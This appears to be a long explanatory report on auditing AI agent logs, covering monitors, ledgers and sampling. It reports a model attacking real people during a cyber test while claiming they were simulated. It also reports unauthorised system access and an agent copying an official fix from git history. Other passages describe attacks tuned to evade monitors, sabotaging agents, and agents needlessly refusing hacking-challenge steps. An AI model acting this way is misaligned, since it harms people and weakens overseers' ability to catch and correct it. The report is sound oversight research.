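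The investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done, but had more difficulty explaining why. In August, AISI was still uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. One explanation comes from the model's written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated as part of the test.

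An auditor who traced the attack backward through the log would reach this reasoning and might stop there, concluding that the model attacked because it thought no real people were involved. AISI's researchers examined that explanation by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the original test. They studied the model's actions and reasoning in these copies and asked it about the scope of the test. If that was the only reason for the attack, the model should have held back whenever it accepted that an attack would harm real people.

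When the researchers asked the model directly, it often said that such an attack would harm real people, yet it still frequently attacked in those same situations. This is evidence that its stated excuse did not drive the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

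The copies in the replay really were simulations, so a model that assumed nobody was real would have been correct. The model's answer to a direct question may also differ from what it assumed while it was attacking. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a model that doubts the harm is real from one that believes it is real and attacks anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

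It is also unclear why newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their outputs were more likely to state that they were being tested, and this awareness may have improved their behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether improved training or test awareness explains the difference.

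One cause of the incident was outside the agents' logs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the agents could not have reached anyone without it. AISI has since changed this practice. A backward trace that uses only the log can go no further back than the first step of the run, so it can miss a decision people made before the run began.

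Tracing one incident also doesn't show how many others there are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate group of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, and discovered that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

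Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

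## Can a shorter record replace rereading the whole log?

Anthropic searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, so Claude didn't have to read most of them, but each new question would need another search. To reduce the reading, overseers who expect many questions can either pick out the relevant passages for each question or have a model write a short summary of every run in advance and use the summaries to answer later questions.

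### Picking out passages for a known question

TRACE, a monitor from June 2026, works in a loop of selecting parts of a run for a closer look, reading them, and making a judgment. On SHADE-Arena tasks it had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 0.713. If both figures cover the same runs, its precision was about 62%, so nearly four in ten of the runs it flagged were harmless.

In 2026, Rauno Arike and colleagues introduced a simpler design that divides the work between two models. An extractor reads the whole run and selects the steps that look most suspicious. An evaluator sees only those steps and gives the run a suspicion score. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this design in *Back to Basics* (2026) on 1,037 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 did a system administration job while secretly carrying out an attack, such as stealing credentials or weakening a firewall. An earlier team had reworked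 the attacks until monitors rated them less suspicious.

The basic design often failed with six inexpensive models as monitors. Ben-Levi's team had AI agents classify 1,200 of the failures. In 621, the monitor missed the harmful action altogether. In 273, it described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation, and in 272 it recognised the attack but scored it too low. In the other 34, it found only part of the attack.

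They then added automatic hints to the log. The hints pointed out steps that touched the same file, matches to known attack patterns, and effects that the user's task did not authorise. Complete misses became much rarer, and most of the remaining failures came from the monitor's judgement. The team also tested which of the two models needed to be stronger, using AUC, the same measure as Zhao's ROC-AUC. Here it is the chance that a random harmful run gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. With hints in place, the results on 400 runs were:

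| Extractor | Evaluator | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |

Upgrading the evaluator helped far more than upgrading the extractor. The hints may have made the extractor's job easier, although Ben-Levi and colleagues say that Arike's team found the same pattern. Using a stronger model as the evaluator costs relatively little, because the evaluator reads only a few steps. But even the best pair of extractor and evaluator in the table missed about half of the attacks.

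An extractor still has to read the whole log once, and it chooses steps with particular concerns in mind. The extractor in this study followed the same rule as the SHADE-Arena monitor, that merely accessing sensitive information is never suspicious. If a company later wants to know whether its agents opened medical files, it can't rely on the saved excerpts and will need an extractor to read every run again.

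### Writing the account before anyone asks

Yang and colleagues, who found that long logs make monitors suspicious of harmless runs, also tested a remedy. One model read the full log and wrote a ledger in neutral terms, and a second model scored the run from the ledger alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the suspicion gap between harmful and harmless runs stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation in logs of more than 50,000 tokens, where the ordinary monitor's gap was almost zero. The neutral request for facts also ended the refusals. In the split-payment runs, however, the ledger was sometimes so neutral that the second model did not see how serious the pattern was.

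Those ledgers were still tied to known questions, because the first model had separate instructions for each of the four violations. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan and colleagues instead give a writer model the run but no audit questions, and ask it for facts without judgements. Later, a reader model gets the ledger and one question, but not the log, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. In the main tests, both models were Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model.

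They compared two forms of ledger. The *structured* ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions that changed something, a count of operations, and the user's explicit limits. One section compares each identifier the agent used with the values it had seen earlier. In the invoice run, that section could expose the fraud by setting the account number on invoice C beside the one on the supplier list. The *narrative* ledger is a chronological account in prose, with a target of about 1,100 tokens. A shortened one for the invoice run might read:

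> The agent searched the inbox and read invoices A, B and C. It opened the supplier list. It paid all three invoices, using the account number on each. It exported the contact list, uploaded it to a file site, and emailed Dana the total.

The test used 900 existing runs. SHADE-Arena supplied 300, half of them with a completed hidden task. Another 300 came from τ-bench, where agents handle airline and retail customers, and 300 from the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the customer can also use tools. The researchers wrote three types of rule for these runs:

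| Type of rule | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One forbidden action, with its tools named | No purchase through any of the listed booking or payment tools |
| Paraphrased | The same rule in ordinary words | No purchase or reservation, including a flight, hotel or money transfer |
| Compositional | Several facts together | No email to an address that is absent from the user's messages |

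SHADE-Arena and τ-bench both have one set of each of the three types. τ²-bench has only the first two types, which makes eight sets. A script computed the correct answers from the tool records. For the email rule, for example, it compared every recipient's address with the addresses in the user's messages.

Scripted labels don't depend on a model's opinion, but they restrict the test to rules that a script can check. A company with the original tool records could answer these questions perfectly by running the same script. So the experiment is better evidence of whether ledgers keep facts than of whether anyone should use them for these rules. Nagarajan's team did not compare ledgers with turning each rule into code.

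### When a ledger pays for itself

A ledger costs tokens before anyone has asked a question. Let $c_W$ be the cost of writing it, $c_R(x)$ the cost of checking one question against the full log $x$, and $c_R(\ell)$ the cost of checking one against the ledger $\ell$. For $k$ separate questions, rereading costs $k\,c_R(x)$ and the ledger costs $c_W + k\,c_R(\ell)$. The ledger is cheaper when

$$k > \frac{c_W}{c_R(x) - c_R(\ell)}$$

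For an average SHADE-Arena run, writing a narrative ledger takes about 31,900 tokens, almost all of them for reading the log. A check takes about 30,000 tokens with the full log and 2,100 with the ledger:

$$\frac{31{,}900}{30{,}000 - 2{,}100} \approx 1.14$$

Rereading the log uses slightly fewer tokens than the ledger for one question, but the ledger uses fewer in total from the second question on. Answering eight questions took 45,800 tokens with a structured ledger, 48,800 with a narrative one and 240,400 by rereading the log each time.

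For an archive of 10,000 such runs, answering eight questions would take about 490 million tokens with narrative ledgers, instead of 2.4 billion without them. Each further question would take about 21 million tokens instead of 300 million. But the company would use about 320 million tokens to write the ledgers, even if nobody asked anything.

A ledger saves less when the log is shorter. Answering seven questions about a τ-bench run takes 13,700 tokens with a narrative ledger and 29,700 by rereading the log. On τ²-bench, the ledger uses fewer tokens than rereading only from the third question on. These totals count the tokens a model writes and reads equally, although providers usually charge more for written tokens. If a written token costs four times as much, the τ²-bench ledger is cheaper only from the fifth question on, when it saves about 7%.

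A structured ledger saves far fewer tokens when the reader can answer all the questions in one call. In a separate test with ten rules for a calendar agent, checking the rules one at a time took 504,000 tokens by rereading the log and 62,000 with a ledger. Checking all ten in a single call took 51,000 and 48,000 tokens respectively, with almost identical accuracy. A company that already has its ten questions can ask them together and use a ledger for questions that come up later.

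*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) found a similar pattern outside auditing, with a model that worked on a text before users asked about it. When ten questions shared a text, the model's weighted token use per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with one question per text. The weighting counted each token used while someone waited for an answer as ten tokens used in advance. No one is waiting during an overnight audit, so it would gain less from working ahead.

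### Accuracy against rereading

On every set of rules, the small model did at least as well with the narrative ledger as with the full log. These are the AUC scores, along with those of a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, that read the full log. In the last column, the small model read a list of tool calls and identifiers that a script had extracted:

| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B | Full log, 12B | Full log, 31B | Scripted list, 12B |
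|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, atomic | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrased | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
| SHADE-Arena, compositional | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| τ-bench, atomic | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| τ-bench, paraphrased | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| τ-bench, compositional | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| τ²-bench, atomic | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
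| τ²-bench, paraphrased | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

The ledger reader's lead over the same model with the full log was statistically significant on four sets: SHADE-Arena compositional, both simpler τ-bench sets, and τ²-bench paraphrased. The larger model scored higher than the ledger reader on five of the eight sets.

The ledger reader scored 0.777 on SHADE-Arena's compositional rules, against 0.713 for the larger model. Most of that lead comes from the rule against emailing addresses the user never mentioned, which 93 of the 300 runs broke. In their yes-or-no verdicts, the ledger reader missed 20 of those 93 runs and the larger model missed 69. The small model with the full log missed only 6, but it also flagged 198 of the 207 runs that followed the rule.

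Even here, the ledger reader missed many violations. When Nagarajan and colleagues set cut-offs that capped the false-positive rate at 10%, it caught 60% of the compositional violations, compared with 45% for the larger model and 6% for the small model with the full log.

Ledgers also made the small model less sensitive to how the rules were worded. When the rules no longer named the tools, its accuracy with the full log fell on all three benchmarks, while its accuracy with the ledger changed by less than 0.02. Another test made a small edit to a rule that reversed the correct verdict on the same run, such as raising a spending limit just above what the agent had spent. The small model judged both versions of the rule correctly for 88% of pairs with the ledger and 60% with the full log. The larger model did so for 92% with the full log.

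Much of the ledger's advantage may come from having the actions already set out in order. When the researchers made the small model list the relevant actions in the full log before deciding, they found no significant difference from the ledger, after excluding answers that ran out of space. But the model still had to read about 30,000 tokens for every SHADE-Arena question, more than it had to read with the ledger.

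The scripted list was the cheapest record and did best on simple τ-bench and τ²-bench rules. In half of the τ-bench runs, it had an unfair advantage because it included tool-call details that the other readers couldn't see. It was no better than guessing on τ-bench's compositional rules, partly because it left out the user's messages.

### More text can make the reader worse

The reader did worse with the narrative ledger and the full log together than with the ledger alone. Adding the log lowered AUC from 0.777 to 0.691 on SHADE-Arena's compositional rules and from 0.920 to 0.789 on τ-bench's paraphrased rules. Putting the log before the ledger recovered about half of each loss, so the order mattered as well as the length. These losses fit the earlier evidence that long logs impair a monitor's judgement, though they come from one small model.

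Cutting the text without regard to its content didn't work either. On 100 SHADE-Arena runs with atomic rules, the narrative ledger scored 0.882, a concise summary scored 0.743, and a general-purpose compression tool scored 0.513 with output about as long as a ledger. The first version of the narrative ledger scored 0.818. It had a 1,600-token limit, and 61 of its 100 ledgers broke off in the middle of an action.

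A ledger needs to keep each action together with its details. The researchers examined 611 successful SHADE-Arena actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Narrative ledgers kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, and the untrained model's structured ledgers did so in 30%. Most of the losses happened because the writer grouped repeated actions. One structured ledger listed ten ticket purchases as a single line with no amounts, so it can't be used to check a spending limit.

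### Where ledgers lose the evidence

Ledgers did badly on 159 computer-use runs, in which agents worked with files and typed commands. The small model had to judge whether the agent had carried out one of the benchmark's types of attack. It scored 0.896 with the full log and 0.770 with the narrative ledger. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which filled 14,000 to 15,000 of the average log's 16,800 tokens.

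The researchers looked at 20 attacks that the small model caught in the full log but missed in the structured ledger. In eight cases, the ledger did not contain the evidence, such as a falsified salary or a command shortcut that secretly copied documents to a hidden folder. In six, the evidence was there but the model overlooked it. Adding the log's state-changing actions to the ledger raised the score from 0.743 to 0.855, but the model then had to process 14,900 tokens, which eliminated most of the token savings.

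A more capable model can lose even more. On 107 of the computer-use runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.922 with the full log, after an adjustment for length. When it judged from ledgers it had written itself, it scored between 0.664 and 0.756, depending on the instructions. The gains seen with Gemma may therefore not carry over to stronger models.

The ledger also worked poorly for rules about the content of messages. One rule forbade sending someone's private information to another person, and another forbade transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. A script could not label violations of these rules, so two Claude models did, and a researcher settled their disagreements. The small model averaged 0.685 with the full log and 0.559 with the narrative ledger, only slightly better than guessing. A ledger may record that the agent emailed a colleague without mentioning that the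 email contained a patient's address.

In the τ²-bench runs, the narrative ledger did not always make clear who had acted. Customers could turn on roaming on their own phones, but one rule forbade the agent from doing it for them. In 14 runs that followed this rule, the ledger mentioned that roaming had been turned on without making clear that the customer had done it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these 14 runs as violations, and none of the other 247 runs that followed the rule.

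### A missing fact stays missing

A monitor that rereads the log may overlook the patient's address when checking one question and notice it when checking the next. But if the writer left the address out of the ledger, every later reader will miss it, however capable. Comparing several readers' answers won't help, because they all work from the same incomplete ledger.

The reader may also give no sign that anything is missing. When the small model read the narrative ledgers, it gave the lowest possible suspicion score to 36 of the 43 runs that broke the rule on private information. Nagarajan and colleagues did not check how many of those 36 ledgers lacked the evidence. But a team that opened the full log only when the model gave a higher score would not have looked at those runs.

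The researchers therefore advise organisations to keep the raw logs, and to have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. Deleting the logs would save storage, but any detail missing from the shorter record would be lost for good. For example, the short ledger of the invoice run records that the agent "opened the supplier list" but omits the old account number. If the company later asks whether any payment went to an account other than the one on its supplier list, an auditor would need the log to compare the two numbers and see the fraud.

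## What can reviewing a sample establish?

Even with ledgers, a model has to read every log once. With sampling, reviewers read only some of the logs and infer what the rest contain. If they choose the logs at random, a few simple formulas give the limits of that inference.

### The chance of opening a bad run

Suppose a problem occurs in a fraction $p$ of trajectories, and a reviewer opens $n$ of them at random. Each has a chance of $1-p$ of being free of the problem, so the chance that at least one of them contains it is

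$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A person who reads fifty random runs has only a 5% chance of opening one with a problem that occurs once in 1,000 runs. For a 95% chance, she needs about 3,000:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.001)} \approx 2{,}994$$

She also has to recognise the problem when she sees it. If she recognises a share $r$ of the cases she opens, $rp$ replaces $p$ in the formula. If $r$ is 60%, she needs about 5,000 runs.

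| The problem occurs in | Runs needed if she recognises every case | Runs needed if she recognises 60% | Hours for the smaller number, at half an hour a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 300 | 500 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 5 million | 1.5 million |

Half an hour is roughly what the experts behind Who&When spent on each failed run.

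The 60% column assumes that she is equally likely to recognise every case. If she instead recognises all of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, opening more runs will not help her find the subtle ones.

Finding one case also reveals little about how common the problem is. If reviewers find one case in 3,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is about one in 120,000 to one in 540.

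### When the sample is clean

A reviewer who finds nothing can still put a ceiling on the frequency. The ceiling is the value of $p$ at which a sample of that size would have had only a 5% chance of coming up clean:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a problem appears in none of $n$ randomly sampled logs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency at about $3/n$. The rule works well for samples of more than 30. After 300 clean logs, the problem could still affect up to 1% of runs, and after 3,000 up to 0.1%. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of cases, the limit rises to $5/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered the rule as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

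Samples of a few hundred are common in research on agents. In *CAVEAT* (2026), for example, which tests agents that choose products for a user, researchers drew 200 runs uniformly at random. One researcher read some of the runs without a set scheme, then wrote a codebook and applied it to all 200. A behaviour that appeared in none of the 200 could still occur in up to 1.5% of runs, or 150 in an archive of 10,000.

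The ceiling is an upper limit on how often a harm occurs, not an estimate of its frequency. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when they enter further calculations. Suppose a company looks for 20 kinds of harm in 300 logs and finds none. If it adds up the 20 ceilings of about 1% each, it will plan for harm in 20% of its runs. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and using the whole range of plausible frequencies.

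A clean sample is also evidence only about the collection it came from. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A random sample of the transcripts it did search, however large, would have provided no information about the omitted set.

### Harms too rare to sample

A company that reviews 3,000 logs and finds no problems may reasonably stop worrying about badly worded emails, but it has learned almost nothing about whether an agent will wipe a hospital's records once in a million runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour with a probability of one in a million may still occur thousands of times a day at the scale on which people now use these models.

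Estimating how often a rare event happens takes more samples than finding a single case. If the event has a probability of one in 100,000, about 300,000 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one case. A reliable estimate of its frequency may need around a million samples, which would contain about ten cases.

An AI monitor could read three million logs, but at 30,000 tokens each, it would have to process 90 billion tokens. If a harm occurs once in a million runs, even a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each actual case.

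Researchers can use fewer samples if they steer a model toward the rare behaviour and then correct for the steering, a technique called importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 steered samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Weighted ensemble sampling, the method in the other paper, concentrates on partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare behaviour. Both methods estimate how likely a model is to misbehave by generating new outputs, so they can't find misbehaviour in an archive of finished runs.

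### Whole runs or single steps

A team can spend the same reading time on a fifth of the runs or on a fifth of the steps in every run. In the invented invoice run, a reviewer can recognise the fraud only by reading three steps together: the invoice at step 5, the supplier list at step 6 and the payment at step 9. If the team samples each step independently with probability 0.2, the chance that all three are in the sample is

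$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or less than 1%. Sampling whole runs gives a 20% chance, 25 times as high.

For a harm that a reviewer can see in one step, such as the upload at step 11, both methods have a 20% chance of including it. If an agent makes ten such uploads in a run, sampling steps has an 89% chance of including at least one, while sampling whole runs still has a 20% chance. Sampling steps is therefore better for simple, repeated violations, and sampling whole runs is better for harms that emerge from a combination of steps.

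Whole runs have a statistical cost, because steps in the same run tend to resemble one another. For *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), researchers wanted to check AI-generated labels of what agents did on a computer screen. They sampled 313 of 3,042 runs, which gave human experts 3,487 steps to judge, a tenth of the total. If $m$ is the average number of steps per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between steps in the same run, the sample is worth about

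$$\frac{\text{number of steps}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With 11 steps per run and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,487 steps would be worth only about 1,700 for measuring how often something happens in a step. The true correlation could be higher or lower.

### Giving risky runs a higher chance

Most runs in a random sample are harmless, so a team may prefer to review more of the ones that look dangerous. The proportion of harmful runs in such a sample will be higher than among all runs, but the team can correct for this if it knows the chance each run had of being in the sample.

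Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 runs involved a payment or an upload. The team reviews 600 of these and 450 of the other 9,000, and finds 12 harmful runs in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw proportion is 14 out of 1,050, or 1.3%. But each run in the first group had a 60% chance of selection and each run in the second had a 5% chance, so a harmful run from the second group has to stand for 20 runs:

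$$\frac{12}{0.6} + \frac{2}{0.05} = 20 + 40 = 60$$

The corrected estimate is 60 harmful runs, or 0.6% of the archive. Two-thirds of them are in the group that looked safe.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a harmless one, and $\pi_i$ is the run's chance of selection, the estimated total is

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

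Over many samples, each harmful run is drawn a fraction $\pi_i$ of the time and adds $1/\pi_i$ to the sum when it is, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate from a single sample can still be far off. With only two harmful runs found in the safe-looking group, the true number there could be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

The correction fails if some runs have no chance of selection. Suppose the team samples only runs with a payment or an upload. If an agent crashes a charity's website with too many requests but makes no payment or upload, its run will never be sampled. Weighting can't correct for such missing runs, so the estimate will be too low, and the team won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

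Pinterest has used risk-weighted sampling daily for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company draws each item with a probability proportional to

$$\text{views} \times (s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $s$ is a risk score from a safety model and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the score matters. The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps every item in the draw. A language model then labels the sampled items, and Pinterest weights the results. For agent logs, a team could leave out the views and use a risk score for each run.

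At the same labelling budget, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the uncertainty in the estimate by about 46%. But at $\gamma = 4$ the uncertainty was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, because a few unlikely items with very large weights dominated the result. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but became less precise.

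Weights can't correct a reviewer's mistakes, however. When the reviewer's recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ are known, the measured rate gives the true one:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a measured rate of 0.19% corresponds to a true rate of 0.1%. But if the false-positive rate is actually 0.15%, the same measurement corresponds to a true rate below 0.05%. A team measuring a rare harm therefore has to know its false-positive rate very precisely. Pinterest checks its rates by having people review a random part of each day's sample.

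### Choosing logs that are worth reading

Teams often sample to understand what agents do rather than to measure a rate. For this, Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing runs of different lengths, runs from every score category, and runs that barely passed or barely failed. They also recommend tasks where repeated attempts had very different scores, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reviewers should oversample rare but important categories. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental health crisis, for instance, those conversations should make up more than 5% of the sample.

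The guide's own example started with unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking challenges. The researchers read some low-scoring runs and found that agents were refusing steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they wrote instructions for an AI reviewer and compared its answers with human labels. During that comparison, they noticed agents that abandoned a task by calling it unsolvable, and they widened their definition of refusal to include these cases. The guide does not specify how large such a comparison sample should be, and it cautions that exploratory reading is not rigorous evidence of how common a behaviour is.

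Reviewers can find more informative runs by looking for simple signs of trouble. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) picked customer-service runs using signs that a program can compute without calling a model, such as loops, failed actions and a user who disengages. Annotators found 82% of these runs informative, compared with 74% of runs chosen by simpler rules and 54% of random ones. But the invoice run would probably show none of these signs, since the agent worked smoothly throughout.

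*EviSearch* (2026) shows that such a selection can miss most of the errors. Its agents extract data from reports of clinical trials, and people check the entries on which the agents disagree. These entries made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors, so the other 60% were in entries that were not selected. Checking the entries in dispute raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while checking the same number at random raised it only to 93.0%.

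A team can later calculate rates from a deliberately uneven sample if it recorded each run's chance of selection. For *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), researchers reviewed 87 of 1,125 runs. They took all 14 runs that automatic checks had left unverified, plus one from each of the other categories, and stated that the proportions in this sample do not estimate error rates. *Harness-Bench* (2026) oversamples failures, with 60 imperfect runs for every 20 perfect ones, but its records include each run's chance of selection, so anyone can weight the results.

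### Placing a limited number of checks during a run

In a team of agents, one agent's error can spread to the others, so reviewers may want to check some of the work before the run ends. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, place a fixed number of checks using a graph of which outputs feed into which. They give each output a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \text{rounds since its agent's last check} \times (1 + \text{number of later outputs that depend on it})$$

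Suppose an output feeds four later ones. Its weight is 5 if its agent was checked in the latest round, and 15 if the agent was last checked three rounds ago. An unchecked output adds its weight to everything downstream until the path reaches a check. The system places the first check where it would remove the most weight, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out.

At each check, an AI auditor reads everything between that point and the previous checks upstream, so it can catch a bad message from an agent that was not selected. A sample of isolated steps might miss that message. If the auditor finds a problem, the system blocks the output and reruns only the affected part.

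Wang, Lin and colleagues told 20% of the agents to sabotage the task, for example by inserting false claims. They tested the system on 150 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard and on a task in which agents develop research ideas together:

| Possible points checked | Reasoning score | Tokens | Research score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage, no checks | 0.920 | 5,400 | 0.897 | 23,000 |
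| Sabotage, no checks | 0.393 | 6,800 | 0.377 | 29,100 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 6,900 | 0.757 | 33,200 |
| 40%, chosen at random | 0.820 | 8,000 | 0.821 | 37,400 |
| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8,200 | 0.902 | 38,500 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9,600 | 0.906 | 42,900 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11,300 | 0.897 | 46,800 |

With the same number of checks, BRA-Audit's placement scored higher than random placement on both tasks. On the reasoning questions, the difference was about six out of 150. Random placement recovered most of the lost performance, so having checks mattered more than where they were placed.

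Checking more points also caused more false alarms. On reasoning runs without sabotage, the auditor wrongly flagged none when it checked 20% of the points, 4.7% at 40% and 12% at 100%. But checking fewer points meant more work to redo. At 20%, the reasoning runs used almost four times as many tokens on repairs as on checks.

These scores measure whether the team completed its task. They would not drop if an agent leaked a contact list without affecting the answer. Because BRA-Audit picks its checkpoints by a fixed rule, reviewers can't weight the problems it finds to estimate the total number. A predictable rule could also help an agent that wants to avoid the checks.

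### Sampling what a search left behind

The logs that a query-targeted audit didn't flag may still contain cases of the harm it targeted. Lawyers face the same problem with the documents a search excludes, which they call the null set. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the null set, and the share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which a court found such a test reasonable and proportional. The other side would receive any relevant documents from the sample and could use them to request a further search.

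Suppose an audit leaves 10,000 logs unflagged and a reviewer finds nothing in a random 300 of them. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged logs could contain the harm, which is about 100 misses at 95% confidence. If the audit itself found 50 real cases, its recall could be as low as

$$\frac{50}{50 + 100} \approx 33\%$$

If it found 900, the same clean sample would put its recall at 90% or more. An elusion rate therefore means little until someone compares the possible misses with the cases found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives the extreme example of a search that finds nothing. If 1% of the documents are relevant, its elusion rate is still only 1%.

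A sample can leave wide uncertainty. In the lawsuit between O2COOL and Deal Genius, the null set had 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That implies about 490 missed relevant documents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to about 1,800.

Sampling only the null set also misses mistakes by the people who read the flagged items. If a monitor flags 85% of the harmful runs and a person recognises 85% of those, the combined recall is 72%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional body for legal document review, warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high for this reason.

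Grossman and Cormack propose combining three random samples: 400 documents that the review selected, 400 that people rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. An independent reviewer judges all 2,400 in mixed order, without knowing which group each came from. For agent logs, the groups would be confirmed harms, alerts that people dismissed, and runs that the monitor never flagged.

Grossman and Cormack note that most of the relevant documents in a case are typically similar and of minor importance, while a few unusual ones may matter a great deal. A review that systematically misses those few is inadequate however high its recall, so they also recommend searching the excluded documents for unusual examples.

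The ceiling from an elusion test, like a recall figure, applies only to the harm the reviewer was looking for.

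## How can reviewers find harms nobody thought to ask about?

A reviewer can see a harm nobody asked about and mistake it for ordinary work. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in published software. The project's git history, the record of changes to its code, still contained the later change that fixed the fault. The agent ran `git log`, which lists past changes, and retrieved the official fix instead of working one out.

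Zhong and colleagues showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. Claude called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, Claude flagged the action immediately.

This was one action from one run, so it can't show how often AI reviewers make the same mistake. Claude's first answer also seemed reasonable, because programmers often read git histories. But the case shows a weakness in any review that relies on a monitor's general sense of what looks wrong. Claude could recognise the exploit once it had a description, but nobody can write that description until someone has discovered the exploit.

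### Comparing groups of runs

Zhong and colleagues built a tool, also called Hodoscope, to help people make such discoveries. It points reviewers to actions that are common in one group of runs and rare in others, without judging whether those actions are wrong. This comparison is useful because misbehaviour is often spread unevenly. For example, a strong model may cheat in ways that a weaker one does not, or a model may exploit a loophole that exists in only one benchmark.

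The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. Hodoscope then works in five steps:

1. It splits every run into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out the names of files and projects, so reading part of a file gets nearly the same summary in any project.
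3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Hodoscope uses these to place the actions on a flat map, where similar actions sit close together.
4. It measures how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and compares the groups.
5. It ranks the actions for a person to read.

For a group $g$ among $K$ groups, the comparison at a point $p$ on the map is

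$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

where $f_g$ is the density of group $g$'s actions. A positive value means that this group does this sort of thing more than the others do.

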